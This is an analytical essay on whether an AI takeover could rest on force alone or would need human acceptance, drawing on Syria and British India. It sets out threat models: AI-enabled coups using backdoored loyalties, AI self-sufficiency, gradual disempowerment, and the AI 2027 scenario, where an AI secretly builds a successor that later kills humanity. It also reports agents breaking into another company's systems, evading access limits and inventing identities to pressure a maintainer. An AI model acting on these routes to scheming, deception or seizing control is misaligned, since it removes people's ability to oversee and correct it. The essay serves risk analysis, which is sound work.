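It was clear after 2011 that millions of Syrians hated the government, but its collapse showed that surprisingly few of its own soldiers would fight for it. Until November 2024 they had manned checkpoints and saluted the portraits, and a rebel commander could not have known which of them would shoot. Each soldier had good reason to stay at his post only while the others stayed. Their pay was wretched, their ally Hezbollah had just come out of a damaging war with Israel, and Russia, which also backed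 the government, was busy in Ukraine.

We also cannot infer from the soldiers' behaviour in 2024 how soldiers had felt throughout the 54 years. Tens of thousands of men had died fighting for Assad earlier in the war. Some were conscripts with no choice, but others evidently thought that his rule was worth defending, or that the alternative was worse. The soldiers of 2024 may have lost that conviction gradually, or may never have had it. After 8 December, crowds pulled down statues of both Assads and celebrated in the squares. Most of them were probably sincere, but anyone who missed Assad had reason not to say so that week.

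## The case that an AI takeover could rest on dominance alone

The case that an AI takeover could rest on dominance alone, meaning coercion without any need to persuade, starts from a difference between soldiers and machines. Bashar al-Assad lost Syria when his soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. Machines at the same checkpoints would have stayed as long as they had power and parts. Past rulers worried about acceptance because they needed people to do things for them. If machines could do all those things, a ruler would have much less reason to worry, whether that ruler was a person or the machines themselves.

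Rulers have needed people for at least five kinds of work: fighting, policing, administration, production and information. People can refuse to do any of them. Soldiers can fire over the heads of a crowd, policemen can arrive late, clerks can lose a file, steelworkers can strike, and a villager can tell the tax collector he doesn't know where his neighbour keeps his grain. Most people never refuse, but a ruler has to allow for the possibility. Arendt conceded that robot soldiers might end rulers' dependence on people for fighting. The argument about AI is that it might also end their dependence on people for the other kinds of work.

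### A human ruler with loyal machines

The fullest version of the argument is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They describe how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. They assume AI systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. These systems would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that do the work of soldiers and labourers.

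They point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. A ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff. Developers could instead train an AI workforce to obey one person, who would not need to win it over.

A would-be ruler could get control of such machines in several ways. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him even when his orders break the law, perhaps during a crisis when nobody wants to delay buying them. The head of an AI company could give his systems a hidden loyalty to himself, which each generation would pass on to the next one it helped design, until some of them were running the army's drones. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over the army's machines. A company with automated factories could build weapons in secret, with no human workers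 to reveal it. Automating part of the army might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

After the coup, the same machines would protect the new ruler from the public. If workers went on strike, he could replace them with machines. Forethought adds that he could also replace the people who had helped him. La Boétie's tyrant had to keep sharing his plunder with his supporters, but a ruler with loyal machines could stop paying his as soon as the machines were ready. He might not need many taxpayers either. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

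The argument is weaker for the period before machines have replaced everyone. A president who has automated half his army still needs the other half to stand aside. In one of the report's own scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. AI would help these plotters fake support, but the trick works only if people believe it, because the plotters still depend on human soldiers and each soldier wants to know what the others will do.

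Somebody also has to choose to make AI systems loyal to one person. Forethought expects pressure on developers to build systems that follow the law, and recommends that military AI refuse illegal orders, come from several suppliers, and answer to more than one official. If governments adopted these rules and they held, machines could refuse to take part in a coup, as reluctant soldiers have sometimes done. But people would have to put that check in place beforehand, because a machine successfully trained to obey one person presumably won't change its mind on the day of the coup, as a conscript can.

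### AI systems that rule for themselves

Much of this also applies to AI systems that take power for themselves. A strike can hurt a regime only if the regime needs the strikers. If robots can replace the miners for a dictator, they can also replace them for an AI system.

A human ruler with loyal machines solves Hume's problem about the guards, because the machines' obedience comes from their training. That solution doesn't carry over so easily to AI systems that rule for themselves, since a great many of them may have to cooperate with nobody in overall command. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a 2024 philosophy paper, that their cooperation depends on whether they can reason well enough to cooperate, whether humans have anything to offer them as allies, and whether they have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. Copies of one system might share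 goals, but systems from rival companies might not. So a ruling AI could still depend on its agents, as Hume thought every ruler does, but those agents would be other machines. Their willingness to go along would have nothing to do with human acceptance unless one side wanted human help against another.

An AI system would also start from a worse position than a president, who can lawfully order the army to buy robots and demand that they obey him. Without that legal authority, the AI system would have to rely on people choosing to hand it control, or deceive them or break into their systems. A human plotter might gain much of that control for it. Forethought considers a case in which someone stages a coup with AI systems that only appear to share his aims. The coup might well succeed until the systems took power from him.

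An AI ruler might also want different things from a human one. A dictator with perfect machines still has to breathe and eat, so he has some interest in keeping the planet fit for human beings. He may also want heirs or admirers, and could keep subjects for these reasons long after he stopped needing their work. An AI system might have no such wishes, in which case it might lose interest in governing people once it no longer depended on them.

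### When machines could maintain themselves

A regime that replaces its soldiers and officials with machines still depends on people if it needs them to keep those machines running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, defines a threshold for independence from people in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the machines and factories already in place.

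This condition is very demanding. Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to use robots to repair power stations, replace worn-out parts and maintain the buildings that house their chips. They might grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once they could gain no more that way, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need to find substitutes for materials that ran out and cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

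Cotra says the threshold depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. A system that could in principle operate a power station may still be unable to keep it running if humans do all the repairs and the site has no robots. She thinks companies would automate quickly once they could, because automation would be cheaper and faster. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

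The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is much too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he put the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen. Six years earlier, he had seen small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still weren't. A human body can work for decades, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week for repairs is not worth having. He also thought that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. If they all vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

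Cotra replied that robots were probably held back mainly by their brains, not their bodies, and that their brains were improving quickly. Companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on the unwritten skills of chip workers, and a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes. Both were extrapolating, and Lee's examples show how long a working prototype can take to spread. But whether rule without acceptance is possible depends less on when the threshold is reached than on whether it can be reached at all, and Lee thought it probably could.

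A regime might not need full self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She and Lee also discuss having workers wear cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them exactly what to do with their hands. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything. He believes it would take tens of millions of workers, though, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

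The number of workers a regime needs matters because a smaller workforce is easier to control by force. A regime that needs thirty million workers, spread across mines, forests and telephone lines, faces something like the problem the British had in India. If it needs only two thousand, it can keep them under guard or reward them so well that they don't want to leave. Guarded workers could still cause trouble. Hobbes observed that a captive owes his master nothing and will escape if he can, and someone repairing a chip machine at gunpoint could deliberately do it badly. Still, the regime would have to worry only about the motives of those two thousand people and could ignore everyone else's opinions.

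### India in 1942 and an AI-run order

The Quit India revolt is a useful comparison because much of the population had turned against the government while many of its agents stayed in its service. In the table, "AI-run order" means an order that has passed Cotra's threshold.

| Function | What the Raj needed from Indians in 1942 | What an AI-run order would need from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Most of its soldiers, in an army that reached about 2.5 million by 1945 | No soldiers, if machines can both fight and repair the weapons |
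| Policing | Nearly all its constables, of whom only a little over 200 deserted | No constables, if drones and robots can watch people and arrest them |
| Administration | Almost all its clerks, a large share of its senior officials, and the princes who governed their own states | No officials, since AI systems would keep the records and make the decisions |
| Production | Taxes and food, cloth, coal and steel for the war, and railwaymen to move them | No workers, if machines can do every step from the mine to the power station |
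| Information | Informers, headmen and policemen who knew the local people and languages | Nothing in order to run its own machines, but knowledge of what people are planning would still have to come from people, willingly or not |

The entries for fighting and policing depend on the one for production. Drones wear out, and a regime that could not make new ones would soon need people's help. Refusal to work in production was also what hurt the British most directly in 1942. Workers shut the Tata steelworks at Jamshedpur for nearly two weeks that August, and a strike in the cotton mills of Ahmedabad lasted about three months. The government badly wanted both back at work. If robots had run the furnaces and looms, the war effort would have continued even if the workers had stayed at home for years.

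Information is the most difficult entry. Cameras can record where everyone goes, and AI systems could read every message, but people who know this will be careful about what they write. Listening devices in people's homes might pick up the kind of jokes that Wedeen's Syrians told there, but people would probably stop telling them, and their opinions would be hidden again. This matters little unless people can still harm the order.

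Governments might themselves put in place much of what the right-hand column lists before any takeover began. In another post, Ajeya Cotra imagines a stage well past bare self-sufficiency, at which every country relies entirely on an automated military and human soldiers would be worse than useless in a battle. She thinks AI systems could trivially take over the world at that point if they wanted to. They wouldn't first have to defeat any human armies, because humans would already have disbanded them.

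### How long it could last

The Raj ended partly because its policemen and officials saw another government coming and began to prepare for it. A regime staffed by machines might not have that problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that it could also avoid most of the other problems that end regimes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of mental work people do.

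Human institutions drift from their original goals as founders die, successors want different things, and later generations reinterpret the founders' instructions. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values perfectly. An institution could keep exact digital copies in many places and use each to correct errors in the others. It would also have AI systems that understood the values, could apply them to new situations, and did not age. They claim that such an institution could, with high probability, competently pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

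This claim is about feasibility, and it assumes that the institution is already secure against outsiders. In the main case that Finnveden and colleagues discuss, most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and defend it. So the argument helps explain how a completed takeover could last, but not how AI systems would complete one. There is also some doubt about whether an AI that stored its values would keep acting on them. An AI ruler that kept improving itself would have to ensure that its successors shared its goals, a problem that human developers have not solved for the systems they build. A very capable AI might solve it. If it didn't, the regime could change its aims or break up without a human rebellion.

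If this argument is right, acceptance loses one of its remaining advantages over force. Gramsci thought that rulers who had won active consent could survive a lost war or a slump better than rulers who relied on fear. A regime that needed no income from its subjects and no courage from its conscripts could survive either without consent. It would also outlive everyone who remembered being governed differently. La Boétie thought conquered peoples came to serve without regret once nobody remembered anything else. Here, forgetting would make the subjects more comfortable but would not make the regime safer.

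### Dissent that changes nothing

Guha held that rule by force always meets some dissent, and there is little reason to think rule by AI would be an exception. People governed by machines against their will would presumably complain, hide things, and sometimes riot. A takeover could still rest on dominance alone, provided that their dissent no longer affected whether the regime survived.

In British India, dissent mattered even when it failed, because the government had a limited number of soldiers and could lose the ones it had. The revolt of 1942 tied down troops in the middle of a war and gave British politicians an idea of what it would take to stay. Guha assumes this kind of dependence when he says that a relation of dominance ends once resistance has eliminated collaboration. But if an AI-run order doesn't depend on anything humans do, there is no collaboration to eliminate. By Guha's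 reckoning, the relation should then be over before it has begun, even though the machines would still be in charge.

So Guha could be right that dissent never disappears but wrong, in the case of an AI takeover, to treat its growth as a threat to the rulers. He was writing about governments that relied on human workers such as porters and clerks, whom an AI might not need.

However, people can do more to damage a regime than refuse to work for it. An AI-run order that needed no human workers would still need cables and power lines, which people might attack as the crowds of 1942 attacked the telegraph and the railways. Bales points out that humans could also fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, or ally with some AI systems against others. If people had sufficiently destructive weapons and could still use them after an attack, AI systems might decide that it was safer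 to leave them alone. So even an order that didn't need people's work would need to be safe from serious harm by them. It could achieve this by agreement, but it could also use force to take away their weapons and guard the power lines, which wouldn't require anyone's good opinion.

### Humans ruled, ignored or removed

If an AI takeover rested on dominance alone, AI systems might rule humans, ignore them or remove them.

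Humans are *ruled* if AI systems give them orders and punish disobedience. Bales suggests that AI systems might do this to get human labour, or to stop humans from shutting them down or building a rival. He thinks both reasons apply only within what he calls a Goldilocks zone of capability. AI systems that are too weak can't rule people at all. Systems that are strong enough may have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger, so they would have no reason to rule. The zone might not exist, if any system able to overpower humanity could also do without it. Or AI might pass through the zone in a few years, ruling people only until it no longer had a reason to.

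Within the zone, force could be much cheaper than it was for earlier conquerors. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1. At $1 an hour, a robot on duty all year would cost $8,760. General Scott had nearly one armed man for every two Cherokees. Matching that ratio with robots would cost about $4,380 a year for each person guarded, more than India's annual output per person today. Matching the British ratio of about 1883, one soldier to 1,250 Indians, would cost about $7 a year per person. A regime could therefore afford far more guards per person than the Raj had while staying well below Scott's ratio.

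Humans are *ignored* if AI systems take control of most of what matters to the future but give people no orders. Bales describes a version in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live well there, but they would have no say in where civilisation as a whole was heading, which he calls disenfranchisement. (If they really ran their own affairs on Earth, it is debatable whether this would be a takeover of human affairs.) In a less pleasant version, people share the planet with an enormous machine economy that takes the best land and heats the air, and their objections go unnoticed. Nobody would be governing them, but they could easily be worse off than under a government that needed their taxes.

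Humans are *removed* if AI systems kill them all or drive them out of every place the systems want, as settlers did to many of the people whose land they took. If AI systems killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, their power stations would soon fail and they would stop running. This is why Cotra links her threshold to extinction in particular. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world earlier and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In that case they would have to rule humans first, whatever they did later.

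Only people who are ruled can accept or reject a ruler. If AI systems ruled people, we could ask everything about those people that historians ask about Indians under the British. If AI systems ignored people, a survey could still record what people thought of the systems, but it couldn't show whether anyone had submitted, because nobody would be commanding or obeying. If AI systems had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to accept the takeover, so requiring acceptance would mean it could never be complete. Hobbes's word "overcome" seems to describe that case better.

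### Why AI systems would take anything from us

The case so far shows that AI systems might be able to do without people, but not that people would lose anything as a result. Bales argues that writers on AI takeover often move too quickly from the first claim to the second.

Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do many different things, from power-over, the ability to make someone do what he otherwise wouldn't. When one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other person necessarily loses, but everyone's power-to can grow at the same time. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can her patients. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, since it rests on the claim that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. So Bales thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this argument alone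 that AI systems will gain power and humans will lose it.

Under the definition of a takeover used here, humans always lose something when AI systems take over, namely the ability to take back control. But Bales's objection is still a reason to doubt that self-sufficient AI systems would take over simply because they could, or that a takeover must also ruin people's daily lives.

Bales himself gives most of the answer. Some ways of gaining power-to leave less for others, because good land and easily mined metals are limited. Whoever uses great power also changes the world that everyone else has to live in. How much humans would lose depends largely on how broad the AI systems' goals are. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, can always use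 more of everything, including whatever people live on. If some powerful systems have goals of this second kind, they could ruin people without giving them orders or seeking their labour.

Even then, AI systems might prefer to buy what they want from humans. Nations often trade when they could fight, since war is expensive and the stronger side can lose. Bales thinks AI systems might trade with humans for similar reasons, particularly if several systems were competing and none was sure of winning. But humans would need something to sell. Their labour would fetch little once machines did every job better and more cheaply, and their land would be safe only while buying it, or doing without it, cost less than seizing it.

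Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than humans and have goals without limits, but that the arguments for expecting this are speculative. That seems fair. The case for dominance alone therefore needs two premises, which rest on different kinds of evidence. The first is that AI systems could manage without humans, which engineers can track by counting the people a chip factory still employs. The second is that AI systems would want something humans have and would not settle for buying it.

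## The case that an AI takeover would need, or would win, human acceptance

Chip factories, mines, power stations and data centres still employ a great many people. An AI system that seized control now would need many of them to keep working, which is one reason to think human acceptance would matter. Acceptance could also matter if persuading people were easier than guarding them. And people might readily accept AI beforehand, giving it one job after another until there was no control left to seize.

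### People who could still refuse

AI research is probably among the kinds of work that AI has taken over most, and people still supervise it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used its own records to measure how much of this work Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude was fully autonomous, which would mean finding a problem, working out a solution, testing it and putting it into use without human involvement.

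An outside review by METR, published in November, reached a similar view after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, mainly because AI was helping with the research. But researchers used the models mostly as assistants. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interpreted METR's conclusion as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw signs that this might change soon. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

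People increasingly check AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, and that its engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review had become the slowest step by the middle of the year. Reviewers can reject the code they read, but a company in a hurry has an obvious motive to reduce how much they review.

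These figures cover only research and software. A model that wrote every line of its successor would still run on chips that people made and electricity from power stations that people repair. Cotra's threshold of self-sufficiency also depends on this physical work, which she guesses still takes tens of millions of people.

Companies can also still stop their own systems, and in 2026 they sometimes did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering the break-in. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it suspended one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, it paused training of its most capable models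 again after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. Anthropic announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The pauses are good evidence that the developers still had control of their systems in the ordinary sense. They are weaker evidence that workers could stop a takeover, because managers ordered the pauses and nobody had to defy an employer. Also, if one company pauses alone, its rivals can carry on. The Next Web describes Anthropic's proposal for a global way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development and check that everyone complied.

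Individual refusals matter too. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

People have to know what they are refusing. La Boétie's million subjects knew who the tyrant was, but people may not know that an AI system has taken control. Suppose one has quietly gained control of a large company. An electrician at the local power station knows of no reason to oppose it, and she keeps the turbines running because it is her job. Even if somebody tells her, she can't easily cut off the data centre without cutting off the hospital on the same grid. She will also want to know whether anyone else is going to stop work.

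An AI system that depends on people to make its chips and supply its electricity could have their collaboration without asking for their consent, because their employers may pay them, as the British paid their soldiers and clerks. The system has a reason to avoid alarming these workers, and perhaps to treat the most useful ones well, but only while it depends on them. It needs much less from the majority, whose jobs have nothing to do with chips or electricity. They could still make trouble, though, and it might prefer to win them over.

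### The price of changing someone's mind

An AI system might try to persuade people even if it could eventually force them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current systems are. The 6,923 participants, mostly in Britain, held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Nobody was told whether the other party was human.

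The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some had prepared extensively. Some had won their places through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. The table shows the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

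| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before replying, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted, it wrote nearly 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the restrictions.

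False claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones were, and whether people thought they had heard lies was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had heard. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

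AI companies charge perhaps ten cents for a persuasive conversation of that length, so one a week would cost about $5 a year per person. That is slightly less than robot guards might cost at the British ratio, and a tiny fraction of their cost at General Scott's. But a garrison as small as the British one holds a country only when most people aren't resisting. Persuasion would save the most money if it let a ruler manage with a small garrison instead of a large one.

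The British had far too few officials to persuade Indians directly, so they relied mostly on landlords, headmen and schoolteachers, who had purposes of their own. An AI system could talk to every villager in their own language and remember earlier conversations. If it ruled mainly by persuasion, it would be hegemonic in Guha's sense, even if it kept some armed drones. It could win in a few years the consent that Guha thought the British had failed to win in nearly two centuries.

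However, changing someone's view of a policy for the length of a survey is much less than winning their consent to be governed, and even these changes mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the issues again, and the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

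A ruler could repeat the conversation every week, but nobody knows whether repetition would strengthen the effect or make people tire of it. The experiments also required no sacrifice. Participants could come round to a policy without paying a new tax or giving up a vote, and they had agreed to the conversation and were paid about £12 an hour for it. Consent to a government has to last even when the government fails people and its opponents explain why, and a 14-minute chat with one persuader can't test that. The AI systems also weren't arguing for their own rule, and listeners might be more suspicious if they were.

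Opponents could have AI systems too, and in an open contest each side's systems would answer the other's, so the ruler might gain little. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the systems can decide which positions they will argue for, so a ruler who controlled them all could make sure that nobody heard the other side. But he would need to stop people from building their own, which would probably involve force. The persuasion might then work only because of the coercion behind it, and it would be hard to say which mattered more.

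The most obvious objection is that a sufficiently strong AI system would have no reason to seek human acceptance. Five dollars a year for each person is a small sum, but a system that did not need human work and was not vulnerable to sabotage would get little for it. Persuasion looks most useful while people still run the power stations.

### Giving the work away

In the argument so far, an AI system takes control and then has to deal with people who may object. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI system planning to take it. People would give it away while running businesses, governments and their own lives.

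One argument starts from the question of why economies and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. A less obvious reason is that companies and governments need people to work for them, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative, whatever their leaders want. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. A café sells people coffee because they have money, and they have money mostly because someone needs their work.

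AI would weaken both kinds of influence if it could do nearly every job better and more cheaply. A firm that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Investors would prefer firms that could copy their workforce instead of training it, and young people would have less reason to learn skills that machines would soon have. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, so companies would care less about what they wanted. Employers would no longer fear strikes, and governments would need voters less.

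Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and protect themselves through politics, because the same companies would by then be using their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That influence would win the companies more freedom to automate, which would make them richer. In the milder outcome, people stay well off but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Once people can't recover their influence, this counts as a takeover under the definition used here, even if no machine has rebelled.

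On this account, acceptance comes before the takeover. Somebody agrees to each step, because the manager wants lower costs, the patient wants a better diagnosis and the minister wants the tax revenue. Nobody agrees to the overall result or is asked about it. Some of the agreement is grudging. A manager who would prefer that no firm replaced its staff may replace hers because her competitors have replaced theirs. This is in her interest given what other firms do, but she might gladly vote for a law that stopped every firm from doing it.

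Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that people would lose their influence if developers found a cheap way to make each AI system do what its user intended. His reply is partly convincing, because people with loyal and very capable AI advisers could ask them how to keep their influence, and the advisers could also bargain and lobby for them. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that making individual systems obedient is not enough. The disagreement seems to be partly about timing. Advisers would help people who still had votes and property to bargain with, but they would be much less use to someone who had already lost her income and whose government no longer needed her.

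*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different part of the argument. It observes that stories of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment and collapsing consumer demand tend to cause wider disruption, including to the investment that pays for new chip factories. And while AI still depended on people, those who were losing out could vote to halt the work or stop it themselves. For the gradual story to end in permanent loss, people must be comfortable enough to let the process continue until they are no longer needed. Their acceptance is therefore more important to the story, since the process might well stop halfway without it.

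### Whose trust comes first in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario called AI 2027. In its "race" ending, people trust the AI systems before the systems kill them.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs in September 2027 that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet members and military leaders, who come to rely on it for hours a day. It could perhaps stage a coup at once, but people might still "pull the plug", so it works through ordinary politics. According to the story, December was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

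The wider public comes to trust the system later. In July 2027 only 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. A leaked memo causes an uproar in October, and in November most people favour negotiating a pause with China. By Christmas the country is cheerful, but mainly because of economic growth and new apps, and few people have used Agent-5 itself. Agent-5 reaches the public in 2028 and manages the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy for it to replace them. In 2029 everybody knows the machines could overpower humanity, and confidence grows each week that they don't. In mid-2030 Agent-5's successor kills almost everyone with engineered diseases.

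So the public comes to trust the AI before the killing but after humans have lost control. If a takeover is complete when it is irreversible, this one was complete around the end of 2027, with the help of six committee votes and the confidence of some senior officials, who together could have switched the machines off. The story therefore supports Hume's claim about the sultan's guards much more strongly than the idea that a ruler needs the goodwill of the governed.

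Public acceptance was still useful in 2028, when there weren't yet enough robots to build an economy by themselves. Displaced workers went to the new industrial zones for very high pay and took instructions from Agent-5 through their phones and glasses. Later the machines got permission to expand into areas where people lived. The system needed public trust to get its factories built, but no longer needed it two years later.

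The AI 2027 scenario is evidence of what its writers find plausible, and they say they aren't particularly attached to the details. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* that one AI system in the story gains astonishing powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thought a world that can cure most diseases by 2029 should also be good at detecting and blocking engineered germs. But people would have to want those defences and get them from a source other than the AI they needed protection from. In the story, hardly anyone sees a need for them because the AI seems so helpful. If Buterin is right, suspicious people would be harder to kill, so an AI planning such an attack would depend on the public's trust for longer than the story suggests.

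AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the group's earlier assumptions by giving OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. Rival AI systems might have more reason to court human allies than a single leader would, although in the original story the American and Chinese systems made a deal with each other instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group now proposes slowing research so that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) does not arrive until 2040. That proposal would make little sense unless the group thought people could still refuse.

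### Consent that the ruler made

In some of these cases, people believe in the ruler because it persuaded them. In others, they accept a series of useful services without seeing what they are giving up. Whether either kind of acceptance would complete a takeover depends on what counts as complete.

Consent that a ruler produces by persuasion easily passes a test based on hegemony, because all hegemony is consent that somebody worked to produce. Gramsci counted the support that the Moderates won from teachers and professors as real. An AI system would be winning support in the same way, with better tools. But Gramsci also expected a leading group to make concessions. A generous income for everyone might count as a concession, though talk alone probably wouldn't.

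The philosopher Bernard Williams seems to rule this consent out, because he held that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if the power itself produced the acceptance. But his principle is about legitimacy. It can be used to judge whether a contented population shows that its government is rightful, but not whether the government is secure. People whom an AI system has deceived into supporting it may have been wronged, but they will still help protect it, for example by reporting a neighbour who cuts a power line.

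Hobbes accepted promises that people made in terror, so he would have had no difficulty with promises won by persuasion. He might have had more difficulty with consent from people who don't know what they are consenting to, because even tacit submission, as he described it, seems to require knowing that there has been a conquest. In AI 2027, Americans in 2029 believe that their elected leaders are still in charge. If they have promised obedience to anyone, it is to the government of the United States. In the gradual scenario, there may be no single power to receive the promise, only many systems that people adopted for other purposes.

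Acquiescence requires much less than acceptance, and people can acquiesce without knowing that power has changed hands. A villager in Bengal who paid his landholder in 1766 as he had in 1764 may never have heard that the revenue now went to the East India Company, but the Company still got its money.

Unseen control is harder to judge under the test of hegemony. It might pass by Guha's proportions, since people would be following advice they trusted and force would play little part in their lives. But Gramsci's active consent requires consent to somebody's leadership. Tuscan landowners who followed Piedmont knew they were doing so and had decided it would benefit them. A woman who lets an AI system choose her doctor, her investments and her reading has agreed to each of those things, but not to being governed by it.

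People who accepted an AI as a helpful adviser may withdraw all their support at once if they learn that it rules them, whereas people who knowingly accepted a ruler have already allowed for that. Millions might learn it on the same day. While AIs still depend on human work, such a discovery could end the takeover, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. Once they can manage without people, the discovery might cause just as much anger, but people could no longer threaten the takeover by refusing to work.
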